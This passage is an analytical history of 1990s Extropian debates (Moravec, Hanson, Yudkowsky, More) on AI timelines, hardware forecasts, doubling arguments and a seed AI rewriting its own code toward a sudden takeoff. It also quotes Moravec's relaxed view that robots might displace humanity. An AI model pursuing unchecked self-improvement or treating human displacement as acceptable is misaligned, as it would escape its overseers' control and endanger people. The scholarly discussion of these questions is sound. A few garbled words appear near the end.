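Hanson suspected a selection effect. He pointed out that many AI researchers had avoided chess, vision and speech because they thought those fields depended on computing power. They had chosen problems that seemed to depend on how much a program knew, so there was no reason to expect faster machines to help them. Wlodzislaw Duch, a computational intelligence researcher at Nicholas Copernicus University in Poland, made a similar point about Japan's "fifth generation" project, which had emphasised how many logical inferences its machines would make per second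 but had achieved little.

Moravec replied that the founders of AI had made a "giant mistake" by trying to capture only the conscious surface of human thought. He argued that most intuition is unconscious and needs trillions of operations per second as well as terabytes of accumulated knowledge. Hanson asked whether Moravec's claim about faster computers would still hold for acquiring those terabytes. Moravec conceded that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers got vastly more computer power overnight, but he maintained that computer power determined the rate of progress under current conditions.

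Later AI mostly supports Moravec here. Language models get their knowledge by training on huge amounts of text, which takes enormous computing power, so the distinction between problems limited by knowledge and those limited by computing has largely disappeared. As Carlsmith puts it, training turns computation and data into software that people wouldn't otherwise know how to make.

But training also undermines dates based on estimates of the brain's computing power. Carlsmith gives the example of an image-recognition program that needs about 10 billion operations to classify one picture and took about a billion times that many to train. Moravec expected factories to train robots on much bigger computers and copy the results into each machine, but he based his dates on the computing power needed to run a mind and did not estimate how much would be needed to train one.

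### Four generations of robots

Moravec expected the extra computing power to show up first in "universal robots", machines that could run programs for many physical jobs, as a PC runs programs for office work. He divided their development into four generations. *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (Moravec, 1994) gives the fullest timetable, and he revised the numbers in 1999.

| Generation | 1994 version | 1999 version | New skill |
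|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2000–2010, 1,000 MIPS, reptile | By 2010, 5,000 MIPS, lizard | Moves around, finds and handles objects |
| Second | 2010–2020, 30,000 MIPS, mammal | 100,000 MIPS, mouse | Learns from success and failure |
| Third | 2020–2030, 1 million MIPS, primate | 5 million MIPS, monkey | Rehearses actions in a simulated world |
| Fourth | 2030–2040, 30 million MIPS, human | By 2040, 100 million MIPS, human | Reasons |

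The 1991 version has the same four decades but gives a computing figure only for the first robots. The 2000 version repeats the 1999 figures. Between 1994 and 1999, Moravec raised his estimate of the computing power needed at each stage by a factor of three to five. He hardly changed the dates, because computers had improved faster than he originally assumed. The 1999 article gives no separate dates for the mouse and monkey stages.

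Moravec expected a first-generation robot to have the brain power of a reptile and the "personality of a washing machine". It would do only what its program covered, so if it banged its elbow on a kitchen cupboard while chopping beef, it would keep banging it. A second-generation robot would have several ways to do each step, such as chopping with the right or left hand, and would score each one. Collisions would lower a score and quick, tidy work would raise it, so a robot that kept hitting the cupboard would gradually switch hands.

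The third generation of robots would practise tasks in simulation. Before cooking in a new kitchen, for example, a robot would run through the job many times and learn from simulated collisions. The simulation would include people, so the robot could also explain that it had put candles on the table because its owner liked candlelit dinners. Moravec thought building the simulators would need thousands of programmers, as well as robots gathering experience.

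Moravec put reasoning last because he expected other people to supply it. While roboticists worked up from lizard-level machines, the rest of the AI industry would go on improving programs that reason, and he thought these would be "quite superhuman" by the time the fourth generation arrived. But such programs knew nothing about the world, so a medical program of the time might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle. A third-generation robot's simulator would supply the missing knowledge. If someone told the robot that the bath was running, it would work out that the bath would overflow, then go and turn off the tap.

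Moravec expected home computers to reach 100 million MIPS before 2030 but human-level robots only by 2040. On these figures, the hardware could be ready about ten years before the software. This gap is the hardware overhang that worried later writers.

### Why he expected small steps

Moravec's argument was partly commercial. In 1999 only about 10,000 mobile robots were working worldwide, and most followed wires buried under floors. The companies that made them were struggling or had already closed. Customers tolerated one failure in six months, but would reject a robot that got stuck in a corner or fell down the stairs after a month without trouble. Moravec believed that 1,000 MIPS was enough for detailed three-dimensional maps, which would make robots reliable enough to sell. He planned to start with a basketball-sized navigation unit that could steer existing factory vehicles, followed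 by $1,000 robot vacuum cleaners, cleaners with arms, and then the universal robot. He expected each product to pay for the next and competition to speed up development.

David Villa, another commentator, asked why anyone should wait. He argued that if a $20 million computer could get close to human intelligence, one costing $30 or $40 million might go beyond it, and the process could then bootstrap itself to very cheap and powerful minds. This is essentially the argument for a seed AI, with extra spending used to start the process. Moravec replied that the real cost would be hundreds of millions of dollars at least, and that nobody who had the money saw the need. Computing power grew exponentially with time but only in proportion to the money spent, so he was happy to work patiently towards AI "around 2020" rather than campaign for a crash project that might bring it a few years sooner.

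Moravec also argued from evolution. Natural intelligence had developed through a long series of animals, each able to survive, so he thought engineers could build intelligence in small steps too, without a great theory. He estimated that evolution had needed at most about 10^18 trials, and engineers could sometimes look at the solutions it had found.

Moravec compared the growth of the largest animal nervous systems with the growth of memory in large computers. Animals had a few hundred neurons about 570 million years ago, and computers had a few hundred bits of memory in 1940. Animals reached 100,000 neurons about 470 million years ago, and computers reached 100,000 bits by 1955. Continuing the comparison to the present, he found that computers grew about as much in a decade as nervous systems had in a hundred million years, which is ten million times as fast.

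The comparison shows only that memory grew quickly. A computer with 100,000 bits of storage in 1955 had nothing like the abilities of an early fish. The more general argument from evolution establishes that a gradual route to intelligence exists, but engineers might find a different one. Evolution's own route may not have been gradual at the end, since the step from chimpanzee to human looks to some people like a jump.

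Moravec expected progress to speed up once the fourth generation of robots started designing its own successors, and he thought the world would then become "ever stranger". He predicted that robots would pass human intelligence well before 2050, and that by 2050 cheap, fast robot scientists would have made most of the discoveries known to science. In 2000 he wrote that robots could displace people from existence "rather quickly". This alarmed him less than it did many others, since he regarded the machines as humanity's children. He forecast a slow climb to human level followed by faster growth, but he didn't say whether the faster growth would take months or decades.

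### The forecast and the record

The hardware arrived roughly on time. Bostrom had calculated that the best supercomputers would reach Moravec's 10^14 operations per second between 2004 and 2008, and his own upper figure of 10^17 between 2015 and 2024. In a 2005 postscript, he reported that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10^14. By 2020, according to Carlsmith, the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku could do about 4 × 10^17, and a single V100 chip costing around $10,000 could do about 10^14. Moravec had forecast that much power for about $1,000 before 2030. That left ten years for the price to fall tenfold, which was more than enough time even at the slowest doubling time people quoted in the 1990s.

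The V100, however, reaches 10^14 operations per second only on arithmetic that it can split into many parallel streams, and Moravec distrusted such machines. He had spent part of 1992 trying to fit a robot program onto a Connection Machine with 4,096 small processors and never got more than about 40 MIPS, compared with 20 from the computer on his desk. When Dan Clemmensen, a systems architect, suggested adding cheap reprogrammable chips to an ordinary PC, Moravec replied that the advantage of special hardware might not last. Clemmensen picked the wrong kind of chip but was right that cheap computing on this scale didn't have to come from a general-purpose processor.

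Moravec's predictions about robots were much less accurate. The best-known robot vacuum cleaner, the Roomba, went on sale in 2002. It was low enough to fit under furniture, and later models returned to a dock to recharge, much as Moravec had imagined. But it didn't lead quickly to cleaners with arms or to anything like a universal robot. In 2010 nobody could buy a person-sized machine that would do almost any simple chore, even though computers far faster than 5,000 MIPS were cheap.

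General-purpose household robots were still at an early stage in 2025. In April the company Physical Intelligence reported in *π0.5* that its robots could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes that weren't in their training data, for example by putting dishes in a sink or wiping up a spill, but that they didn't always succeed. In September the roboticist Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the firm that makes the Roomba, argued in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that human hands depend on touch, but companies were training robots largely on video, which contains no information about touch.

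In 1996 a program called EQP proved a conjecture in algebra that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years, after running for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer. By 2026 AI was proving major theorems, though Moravec's timetable had robots only partway through the monkey stage that year, with human-level reasoning still to come in the 2030s.

What is now called Moravec's paradox is the idea that reasoning is easy for computers but perception and movement are hard. Moravec wrote that researchers discovered this around 1970, when they connected cameras and robot arms to computers that could already prove theorems about as well as a college freshman. The robots took hours to find and pick up a few blocks and often failed, doing worse than a six-month-old child.

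In 1991 Moravec estimated that an average computer was a million times better than a person at arithmetic, about equal at chess or proving theorems, and a million times worse at perception and movement. He attributed these differences to evolution. Our ancestors depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so large parts of the brain do these things very well, and we don't notice how good we are at them because everyone can do them. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and we are bad at it.

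In his 1998 paper, Moravec pictured human abilities as a landscape and computing power as a rising flood. Arithmetic lay in the lowlands, already under water. Chess and theorem proving were in the foothills, which the water had just reached. Locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction were the high peaks. In this picture, he roughly predicted that AI would prove major theorems before there was a competent robot housekeeper.

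Language models fit this forecast less well. Moravec expected social interaction to be one of the last human abilities that machines would match, but language models could hold a good conversation while robots still had trouble with dishes. He also thought reasoning programs would have no common sense until robots gave them a model of the physical world, but language models learned a great deal about bicycles and antibiotics from text alone. His forecast assumed that general intelligence had to be built on an animal's ability to see and move, which turned out to be wrong.

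In 1999 Moravec suggested a way to test his own theory. If computing power was not the key, robots would eventually have enough of it to match the whole brain and still lack particular human or animal skills. Housework looked like such a skill in 2025, but the test is less decisive than he hoped. The internet supplied vast amounts of text for training language models, but there was no comparable data on what hands feel. Robots could therefore fail at housework because they lack data, or good fingers and skin, rather than some fundamental ability that brains have.

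The order of events matters more to the takeoff argument than whether robots eventually catch up. Under Moravec's forecast, people would have had decades of experience with mouse-like and monkey-like machines before they had to deal with a human-level one. But a seed AI needs to write programs and do research, and neither requires hands. His commercial argument held up better, because language models did arrive as a series of products, each helping to attract money for the next, though they skipped the animal stages.

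## The 1996 doubling argument and Hanson's objections

Yudkowsky said how fast progress would become once robots designed their own successors, which Moravec had never done. In November 1996 he told the Extropians that computing power would become infinite four years after computers matched human researchers. Hanson objected the next day, and at greater length two years later.

### How the series reaches infinity

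The argument began as a reply to Hanson, who had written that smarter beings might not improve themselves any faster than we do, because the task could get harder so quickly that each step took longer than the last. Yudkowsky answered on 16 November that this didn't matter, because faster computers would be enough. Computing power doubles every two years. If the researchers are computers too, he argued, it will double every two *subjective* years, as the researchers experience them. Researchers who think twice as fast experience two years in one calendar year.

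The full argument is in "Staring into the Singularity", an essay that Yudkowsky (1996), in *Sites*, announced to the list two days later. A group of human-equivalent computers takes two years to double the speed of computers. Running at the new speed, the group needs only one year for the next doubling, then six months, then three. The total is:

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2 / (1 − 1/2) = 4 years

| Doubling | Time it takes | Total time so far | Speed afterwards |
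|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2 years | 2 years | 2 times human |
| 2nd | 1 year | 3 years | 4 times |
| 3rd | 6 months | 3.5 years | 8 times |
| 10th | about a day and a half | 3.996 years | about 1,000 times |
| 20th | about 2 minutes | just under 4 years | about a million times |

The sum is correct. Infinitely many steps fit into a finite time if each takes half as long as the one before. But to apply it to real computers, one has to assume all of the following:

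- Computers with the raw power of a human brain can do the work of a human researcher.
- The two-year doubling time measures what researchers of constant ability can do.
- Each doubling needs the same amount of thought as the last.
- Thought is the only thing that takes time, so nobody waits for a factory or an experiment.
- There is no physical limit to the speed of a computer.

Yudkowsky knew this argument was shaky. Later that month he posted to the list a letter he had written to someone *Fortune* magazine had interviewed about nanotechnology. The letter, *Nanotechnology* (Yudkowsky, 1996), used a doubling time of eighteen months, which brings the total down to three years. He put the brain at 10^17 operations per second and the computers of the day at 10^12. Closing that gap takes about 17 doublings, or 25 years, and adding the three years gives his date for the Singularity, about 2025.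 He then called these arguments "actually totally implausible". He said they were too optimistic because a dish of bacteria doesn't keep doubling until it outweighs the world, and too pessimistic because bacteria can't think.

The hardware part of this forecast held up well. The supercomputer Fugaku had passed 10^17 operations per second by 2020, but it wasn't running an AI that could do research, so the series of doublings did not start.

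### The first replies

Hanson objected in two sentences that computer power is not the same as smartness, and that Yudkowsky would need a more detailed argument to show that it doubles every two subjective years.

William Kitchen, another member of the list, thought the first of these objections missed the point. The scenario starts with machines that already have human intelligence, so extra speed might be enough. He agreed with the second because Yudkowsky had assumed that computers played no part in improving computers until they became researchers. Engineers already used them to lay out circuits, check designs and simulate chips, and every improvement in computers made these tools better. The number of designers had also grown considerably. So the total intelligence working on computers had been rising for decades, and the result was ordinary exponential growth. Kitchen expected this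 pattern to continue with intelligent machines, perhaps with a shorter but still constant doubling time.

Leitl denied that computing power was still doubling every two years. He thought growth was already levelling off because memory bandwidth (how fast a processor can fetch data) was hardly rising. He expected one jump when massively parallel computers became common, then a halt at the limits of printing circuits with light, until nanotechnology arrived. He was right that parallel machines would matter, but much too pessimistic about growth. Fugaku in 2020 was about 300,000 times as fast as ASCI Red in 1998, a doubling roughly every fifteen months.

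### The exchange of September 1998

Two years later, during the debate he had organised on Vinge's ideas, Hanson said that Yudkowsky seemed to be the only person there willing to defend "explosive growth", meaning a sudden and very rapid expansion of the world economy, and asked for his best argument. The next day, 18 September, Hanson quoted the doubling passage from "Staring into the Singularity" and called it the closest thing to a coherent argument he had seen (Hanson 1998, in *Singularity*).

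Hanson wasn't sure whose computing power was supposed to set the pace, so he considered two possibilities. The first was the power of all humanity, including its computers. But the human population grew for thousands of years before there were any computers to improve. It had also tripled since 1930 without a matching change in the doubling time. (Hanson's post originally left out the "not" in this last point, and he later restored it.) He also asked why animal brains shouldn't count, if raw computation was what mattered.

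The other possibility was that only the computing power devoted to improving hardware counts. This is closer to what Yudkowsky described, and Hanson's objections to it are better. He wrote that doubling times over the previous half-century had not changed in proportion to the number of researchers, though he asked whether anyone had figures on this. He doubted that putting lots of people to work on computers in 1700 would have helped much. He also didn't think anyone would expect the doubling time to halve if the number of researchers doubled the next year.

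Yudkowsky's researchers, however, get faster while their number stays the same, which is not equivalent to hiring more of them. Two engineers may duplicate each other's work, or one may have to wait for the other, but a single engineer who thinks twice as fast has neither problem. Doubling researchers' speed could therefore halve the time even if doubling their number didn't. Hanson's examples do show that history provides no support for the rule, since nobody has ever been able to speed up researchers' brains.

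Damien Sullivan, a list member at Caltech, objected to the essay's phrase "constant, unenhanced minds". Like Kitchen, he pointed out that people use each chip to design the next. He doubted that engineers could have built the chips of 1998 without earlier ones, at least not in two years. Sullivan described thinking as coming up with possibilities, evaluating them and remembering them. People already used paper for much of the remembering, and they were now starting to use computers for the evaluating. He thought the obvious next step was for computers to come up with the ideas too, but he didn't "see why" growth would then be explosive rather than exponential.

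Yudkowsky replied that he had intended the series to illustrate positive feedback, not to prove that it would happen. He agreed that nobody could justify extending the doublings forever or assuming that AIs would have exactly the same abilities as people. Elsewhere in that month's discussion he called the argument from Moore's law "specious", with an exception for researchers in computing. He still thought the scenario was a useful minimum, because it left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and any increase in the quality of thought. Once technology can improve intelligence, he argued, the rate of progress depends on how much progress has already been made, and the human record is no longer a guide.

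Hanson didn't accept the calculation as a lower bound. He said that he and Sullivan had given reasons to think the scenario was far too optimistic in other respects, and that Yudkowsky had to answer those first. His logic is right, because leaving out some things that would speed up growth doesn't produce a lower bound if the calculation also leaves out things that would slow it down.

Hanson also complained that the series was by far the most technical argument about timing on Yudkowsky's web pages. Yudkowsky replied that he could fake an elaborate graph of power, intelligence and speed from EURISKO's runs and past trends in computing, but that it would be a "statistical lie". He preferred to trust his rough models without dressing them up in mathematics, which left Hanson with no numbers to test.

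Yudkowsky gave a better answer to Sullivan's point later in 1998, in a passage that Hanson quoted on the list. He wrote that Moore's law improves hardware and chip-design software, but "not brains". The human engineer in the loop stays the same. Suppose software does nine tenths of a two-year design project instantly. The engineer's tenth still takes about ten weeks, however much the software improves. Decades of exponential growth with people in the loop therefore don't show that growth would stay exponential without them. But some other slow step, such as building the factory, could then limit the speed of growth.

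### The figures Hanson asked for

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), first released as a working paper in 2017, offers an answer to Hanson's question about the number of researchers. The four economists compared research effort with results across industries, products and firms. For Moore's law, they found that doubling the density of chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. They explain that growth stayed exponential because large increases in research effort made up for the falling output of each researcher.

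Hanson had therefore remembered correctly that the number of researchers rose enormously without a matching fall in the doubling time. Yudkowsky's assumption that each doubling needs the same amount of thought was also wrong, because a research team kept at its 1970s size would have made slower and slower progress.

It is less clear that this rescues anyone from the series. Eighteen times the effort, spread over about forty years or twenty doublings, means that each doubling took about 15% more work than the last. If AI researchers faced the same increase while their speed doubled each time, each step would take about 58% as long as the one before, where Yudkowsky had 50%. The total becomes:

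2 / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 4.8 years

If ideas get harder to find at this rate, Yudkowsky's infinity is delayed by less than a year. To prevent it, the work needed for each doubling of speed would have to at least double each time. Over twenty doublings that would be a millionfold increase, whereas Bloom and colleagues found an eighteenfold one.

This calculation uses the number of researchers as a measure of all the effort, which Kitchen and Sullivan denied it was. The engineers of the 2010s had vastly better computers than those of the 1970s. If those computers counted as research effort in full proportion to their speed, the work per doubling would have risen by a factor of about 18 million, and each step for the AI researchers would take 15% longer than the last, so there would be no explosion. The truth is presumably somewhere between the two and depends on how much of the designing the computers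 did, which can't be determined from a count of researchers.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) applies the findings of Bloom and colleagues to AI researchers and also accounts for duplicated work. By what it calls a conservative estimate, 100 times as much research effort for a year is like speeding up research by a factor of only about 30. If the same relation holds for smaller increases, doubling the number of chip researchers would cut a two-year doubling time to about fourteen months, so Hanson was right that it wouldn't halve. To fit a century of technological progress into a decade, the number of researchers would have to roughly double every year. Software can multiply that fast, unlike people, if there are enough computers to run it.

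Some parts of research also don't speed up when the thinking does. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that research involves physical experiments and tinkering. Chip-making is an extreme case. According to *The Revolution Yet to Happen*, a late-1990s paper on the future of computing, the price of a chip factory seemed to double with each three-year generation. AI researchers on the twentieth step of the series would need a new generation of chips every two minutes. Yudkowsky's argument was about hardware, where this objection is strongest. A seed AI that rewrites its own code doesn't need a factory, at least until it reaches the limits of the machine it runs on.

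### What explosive economic growth would take

Hanson had worked out his own view of rapid growth a few months before the September exchange. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998), he noted that computing power had doubled about every two years for half a century, while consumption per person had doubled only about every 35 years. He asked what it would take for the whole economy to grow as fast as computing.

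His answer starts with capital, which in this paper means anything that helps to make what people want, including their skills. Some capital makes goods and some makes more capital. How much goes into making more depends on how patient people are and on what investments are available. The model has three main equations:

- r = p + a × g. Investors want a return r that covers their impatience p (about 3% a year), plus extra if they expect to be richer later. Here g is the growth of consumption per person, and a, which is about 1, measures their aversion to risk.
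- r = i × A. An investment produces a total return A, but the investor gets only a fraction i of it. Other people may copy an invention, for example.
- g + n = s × A. Total growth, which is g plus population growth n, equals the share of capital s that goes into making more capital, multiplied by its return.

Combining them gives:

g + n = s × (p − a × n) / (i − a × s)

(Hanson's appendix has g alone on the left, but his equations and his 1995 figures both give total growth.) Growth becomes explosive as the denominator approaches zero. Hanson assumed that investors get half the total return and estimated that s was 34% in 1995, which gives growth of 3.4% a year. If s rose to 45%, growth would be about 14%, and at 49% it would be 78%.

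People can't make the economy grow at 78% a year just by saving more. That growth rate requires so many good investments that even the worst one anyone makes has a total return of 160%. A technology that makes a few projects extremely profitable isn't enough. Hanson argued that investors race to be first into such projects, and start so early and spend so much that most of the extra profit disappears. He gave the example of Microsoft, which controlled PC operating systems. That control was very valuable in 1998, but Microsoft had competed with rivals to get it.

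The technology would therefore have to improve almost every kind of investment, and Hanson saw bottlenecks everywhere. Even if generating electricity were free, customers would still pay for its transport, which made up most of the price. Computers were getting cheaper very quickly, but it was not getting cheaper as quickly to train people who understood both computers and the business that wanted to use them. He doubted that any single technology could overcome all these bottlenecks soon.

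The accumulated effect of many technologies might. Hanson used historical growth rates to estimate how close the economy had come to the explosive point, where s equals i (taking a as 1):

| Year | Growth per person | Population growth | s as a share of i |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1750 | 0.0% | 0.4% | 13% |
| 1825 | 0.8% | 0.5% | 34% |
| 1905 | 1.3% | 0.9% | 50% |
| 1995 | 2.0% | 1.4% | 68% |

The last column had risen by about a fifth of a percentage point a year since 1825. At that rate it would reach 100% around 2150, which is where Hanson's century and a half comes from. He called this outcome possible but not obvious.

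The date was the weakest part of the paper. In a comment published with Hanson's paper, Bostrom pointed out that the date rested on three data points, since Hanson himself called the 1750 figure very crude. People might also have saved more over time simply because they were less likely to lose everything to a plague or a greedy monarch. Bostrom also thought superintelligence and nanotechnology together would be broad enough to meet Hanson's conditions.

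The argument about bottlenecks is stronger, but it applies only partly to AI. One of Hanson's main examples was the shortage of trained people, which a machine that could do skilled work would remove. It wouldn't remove the need for land, energy, raw materials or regulatory approval. Hanson agreed that superintelligence could have very wide uses. He was more sceptical that early breakthroughs would lead quickly to advanced ones, and he disagreed with Yudkowsky on the same point.

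Hanson gave up the extrapolation almost at once. In July 1998 he told Bostrom that he had included it mainly to show where the economy had been within his model, and that he didn't expect better data to fit a straight line. He was already working on a different approach, which modeled long-term growth as a sum of exponentials and used estimates of world output going back a million years. By 2000 he had developed this into a history of three growth modes, hunting, farming and industry, each growing roughly a hundred times faster than the one before. Hanson took the pattern as weak evidence that another mode might begin within a century, with world output doubling in days. This was far more dramatic than his 1998 forecast, but it still described the growth of a whole economy. When he debated Yudkowsky again in 2008, Hanson counted at most three "storms" in human history in which tools had improved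 other tools on that scale.

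## The 1998 exchange on sudden jumps between Yudkowsky, More and Hanson

The doubling series dealt only with the speed of computers. In September 1998 Yudkowsky made a different argument, in which an AI becomes more intelligent by rewriting its own code. He expected its intelligence to rise in sudden jumps rather than steadily. He was answering Max More, who thought human-level AI would come but doubted that superintelligence would quickly follow. Hanson then spent much of the month pressing Yudkowsky to justify his argument.

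### More's objection

The exchange grew out of a debate on Vinge's ideas. In August, *Upcoming Vinge Singularity Discussion* (Hanson, 1998) invited the Extropians to join in once Vinge had answered the thirteen written comments of up to 1,500 words each. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler and Good were among the 21 people who had not sent one. The open discussion ran from 6 to 20 September, though Hanson and Yudkowsky continued after that.

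More's comment questioned two assumptions. One was that superintelligence would follow human-level AI quickly and almost automatically. He had no doubt that someone would eventually build a human-level AI, and he agreed that faster hardware would make it think faster than a person. But he thought a very fast human-level mind would still have a limited imagination and have to wait for experiments and slower colleagues. Human cognitive scientists hadn't worked out how to make anyone much smarter, and More saw no reason why human-level AIs should do better. He thought large improvements might take years, decades or even centuries.

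The other assumption was that everything would change within weeks once a superintelligence existed. More, who expected a "Surge" rather than a Singularity, argued that a superintelligence would need money and people's cooperation, and would mostly have to work at the pace of existing organisations. Businesses had used computers for decades before their productivity visibly improved.

### Power, efficiency and intelligence

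In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky (1998) called More's first point the best objection anyone had raised, because it was a question about AI and cognitive science and therefore had an answer. His answer used three quantities. Power is the raw computing speed available to the AI, efficiency is how well its code uses that power, and intelligence is what the two together produce.

Intelligence also affects efficiency, because a smarter AI is better at optimising its own code. The better code frees up computing power, which the AI uses to become more intelligent and improve its code again. Total computing power stays fixed in the short term, even if the AI has the whole Internet to run on. It rises slowly with Moore's law, and rises sharply only once the AI is clever enough to design better hardware.

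Whether the loop keeps going depends on how large each gain is compared with the one before. Yudkowsky gave no figures, but a simple series shows the possibilities. Suppose the first round of self-improvement adds 10 points of intelligence on some scale, and each later gain is a fixed multiple of the previous one:

| Each gain as a multiple of the last | First four gains | Total after 10 rounds | Total after 20 rounds | Eventual total |
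|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 10, 9, 8.1, 7.3 | 65 | 88 | 100 |
| 1 | 10, 10, 10, 10 | 100 | 200 | no limit |
| 1.2 | 10, 12, 14.4, 17.3 | 260 | 1,867 | no limit |

In a real AI the multiple would change as the AI improved. A bottleneck is a level of intelligence where the multiple is so low that the gains die out. The Transcend Point is the level past which each gain leads to another at least as large, or large enough to keep the loop going. Yudkowsky also defined a Singularity Point, where the AI starts to increase its power as well as its efficiency.

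The AI can improve a great deal even if each round's gain is smaller than the last. With a multiple of 0.9, its total gain eventually reaches ten times its first-round gain, and with 0.99, a hundred times. Yudkowsky later told Hanson that he presumed the total was always finite. He called the result a bottleneck if the total was small and a breakthrough if it was large.

The series also doesn't show how long each round takes, which might be an hour or a century. Yudkowsky thought an AI might get through some bottlenecks by running for longer, searching ten times as widely and deeply at a tenth of the speed. He doubted this would work if the fault lay in the AI's basic design.

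### Why he expected the jump to start below human level

More had imagined an AI reaching human level and then getting stuck. Yudkowsky replied that an AI with every human ability would already be well beyond human level, because it would combine those abilities with a computer's speed and accuracy. He called this the "AI Advantage". His example was a Kasparov combined with Deep Blue, who could wonder how to get his queen to a certain square, black out for a fraction of a second while Deep Blue examined a million moves, and then have the answer.

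Programming was the most important case. Yudkowsky planned to give an AI a codic cortex, which would let it perceive code directly, watch large parts of a program as they ran, and debug easily. He argued that by the time such an AI matched people at everything else, it would program far better than the people who had written it.

He therefore expected the AI to get stuck earlier, before it understood its own architecture, meaning what parts it has and how they work together. At that stage it could only make its existing parts faster. Once it understood its architecture, it could write new abilities for itself or design a better AI. His precedent was EURISKO, which couldn't program new subjects for itself. He guessed that architecture was the last bottleneck, though he wrote that he attached "no great force" to this.

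Yudkowsky forecast a bottleneck followed by a "snap" upwards. The snap would start below human level, pass it quickly, and stop only when the AI was intelligent enough to develop nanotechnology.

The Darwin Gödel Machine's results are consistent with part of this. Its agents could program well enough to improve their own scaffolding, even though they didn't match people at everything. They couldn't redesign their language model. That is close to the distinction Yudkowsky drew, but it doesn't show that an AI able to redesign its model would meet no further bottleneck.

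### His case for a halt at human level

Yudkowsky also wrote, twice, that More could be right. He noted that all humans have roughly the same intelligence, which might be a coincidence but might also reflect a bottleneck that every mind runs into. He thought "the same place as all the other sentients" was a reasonable guess for where AIs would come to a sudden halt.

The better of his two replies to his own suggestion was that people don't design their own brains. Genes control how a brain wires itself, and being cleverer doesn't make a person better at wiring it. So even if evolution had reached a limit, the limit would come from evolution's way of building brains, not from human-level intelligence as such.

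His other reply was that human intelligence is easy to increase by giving more neurons to a particular ability. He argued that evolution had stopped enlarging the brain because a bigger one would need too much food. But his evidence for the benefit of extra neurons was something he had "personally witnessed", and he admitted it would be difficult to prove without further experiments.

Yudkowsky then considered how an AI's hardware needs might affect the jump. If the first seed AI was very inefficient, it might need a hundred times the brain's computing power even to think crudely and slowly. Once it learned to use that power as well as a brain does, its old level of intelligence would take up only 1% of the machine, and it could use the other 99% to become more intelligent. If the programmers did a much better job, the AI might reach human level on a tenth of the brain's power. It would have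 little room for improvement and might stay at human level through two or three more doublings of computer power. He thought it would get past human level within ten years.

The worse program therefore leads to the harder takeoff, because it leaves a larger hardware overhang. These cases also make the model difficult to test. Yudkowsky wrote that adjusting the amount of power might put a bottleneck almost anywhere. Whether an AI stalled at the level of a mouse, a human or something far above a human, the same three quantities could describe the result afterwards.

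### Hanson's three lessons from past growth

On 7 September Yudkowsky (1998), in *Human AI to superhuman*, posted extracts from his analysis to the list. Hanson asked the next day where his conclusions came from, if not from comparison with other cases in which intelligence had grown. People know and can do vastly more than their ancestors did a hundred thousand years ago, and Hanson drew three lessons from this:

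- People try the easy, valuable improvements first. Smarter people can make any given improvement more easily, but the improvements that are left are harder.
- Growth is social. The whole world economy improves together, and no single creature improves by itself.
- Big, easy wins are very rare. Most growth comes from many small improvements.

Hanson thought people had learned the same lessons from trying to write AI programs. He therefore asked why an isolated seed AI should find a long series of big, easy improvements in its own design.

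He had given examples of the first lesson in his written comment on Vinge. Schools teach the most valuable ideas first, so the benefit of extra schooling eventually falls, even though students also learn how to learn, which ought to make them learn faster and faster. Factory workers also improve more slowly as they gain experience. Average IQ scores had risen steadily for a century as people found better ways to think and teach, but the rise had not accelerated.

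Yudkowsky answered that all these cases have the wrong structure. In human history one thing improves another, as when evolution improves brains, whereas a seed AI improves itself. He wrote that nature contains no intelligence that enhances itself, so comparisons with nature don't help. He based his conclusions on having designed such a system and thought about how it would behave.

Yudkowsky also disagreed with Hanson about what the history shows. He thought Hanson's lessons might fit human evolution over the last 50,000 years, but over longer periods he saw "punctuated equilibrium", a pattern in which species hardly change for a long time and then change quickly. His main example was the arrival of the Cro-Magnons, early modern humans in Europe, which he called a very sharp event. He thought AI research had followed the same pattern, with a few big wins among many failures. He listed the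 wins as EURISKO, neural networks, the speech program HEARSAY II, David Marr's theory of vision and Copycat, a program that made analogies.

Hanson argued that if most progress in AI came from half a dozen big insights, someone could write them on one short page, and anyone who understood the page would be nearly as good an AI programmer as anyone else. He thought this was obviously untrue, so a great many small insights must matter too. Lenat had concluded from his work on EURISKO that researchers had already found most of the big wins and now had to collect large amounts of knowledge.

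Yudkowsky did write the page, describing each of his five big wins in a sentence or two. He described neural networks as capturing a pattern in many small, trainable elements instead of programming it explicitly. He added that the central idea of general relativity can be stated in two sentences but takes years to understand. This doesn't really answer Hanson, because those years are spent learning the physics and mathematics that make the two sentences useful. Yudkowsky agreed that science consists of many small insights as well as a few large ones, and argued only that the large ones matter as much as the small ones.

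Yudkowsky was blunter about Lenat, EURISKO's author. He wrote "Lenat's wrong" and pointed out that Cyc, Lenat's database of common sense, had missed all its major goals. Language models have since supported both Yudkowsky's doubts about entering knowledge by hand and Lenat's view that an AI needs an enormous amount of knowledge.

Hanson also read the Cro-Magnon example differently, arguing that any sudden changes in human history were changes in the *rate* of growth. The number of Cro-Magnons didn't increase a hundredfold in a few years, for example. History therefore gave some reason to expect faster growth in future, but little reason to expect "AI gods in a few weeks". He added that cultures can change what they teach their young, and in that sense already improve themselves.

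Yudkowsky replied that evolution had improved human intelligence, which had then improved culand increased population, but that intelligence had not improved evolution or itself. This is his strongest point against the historical comparisons, since no human culture has been able to redesign the brain. The point is weaker if intelligence includes knowledge and ways of thinking, which people do pass on and improve, and Hanson was using the word in that wider sense. The Cro-Magnon example can't support the claim that a self-improving system would make a sudden jump, because by Yudkowsky's account the Cro-Magnons weren't improving their own intelligence.

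### Vinge's ranking and Hanson's complaint

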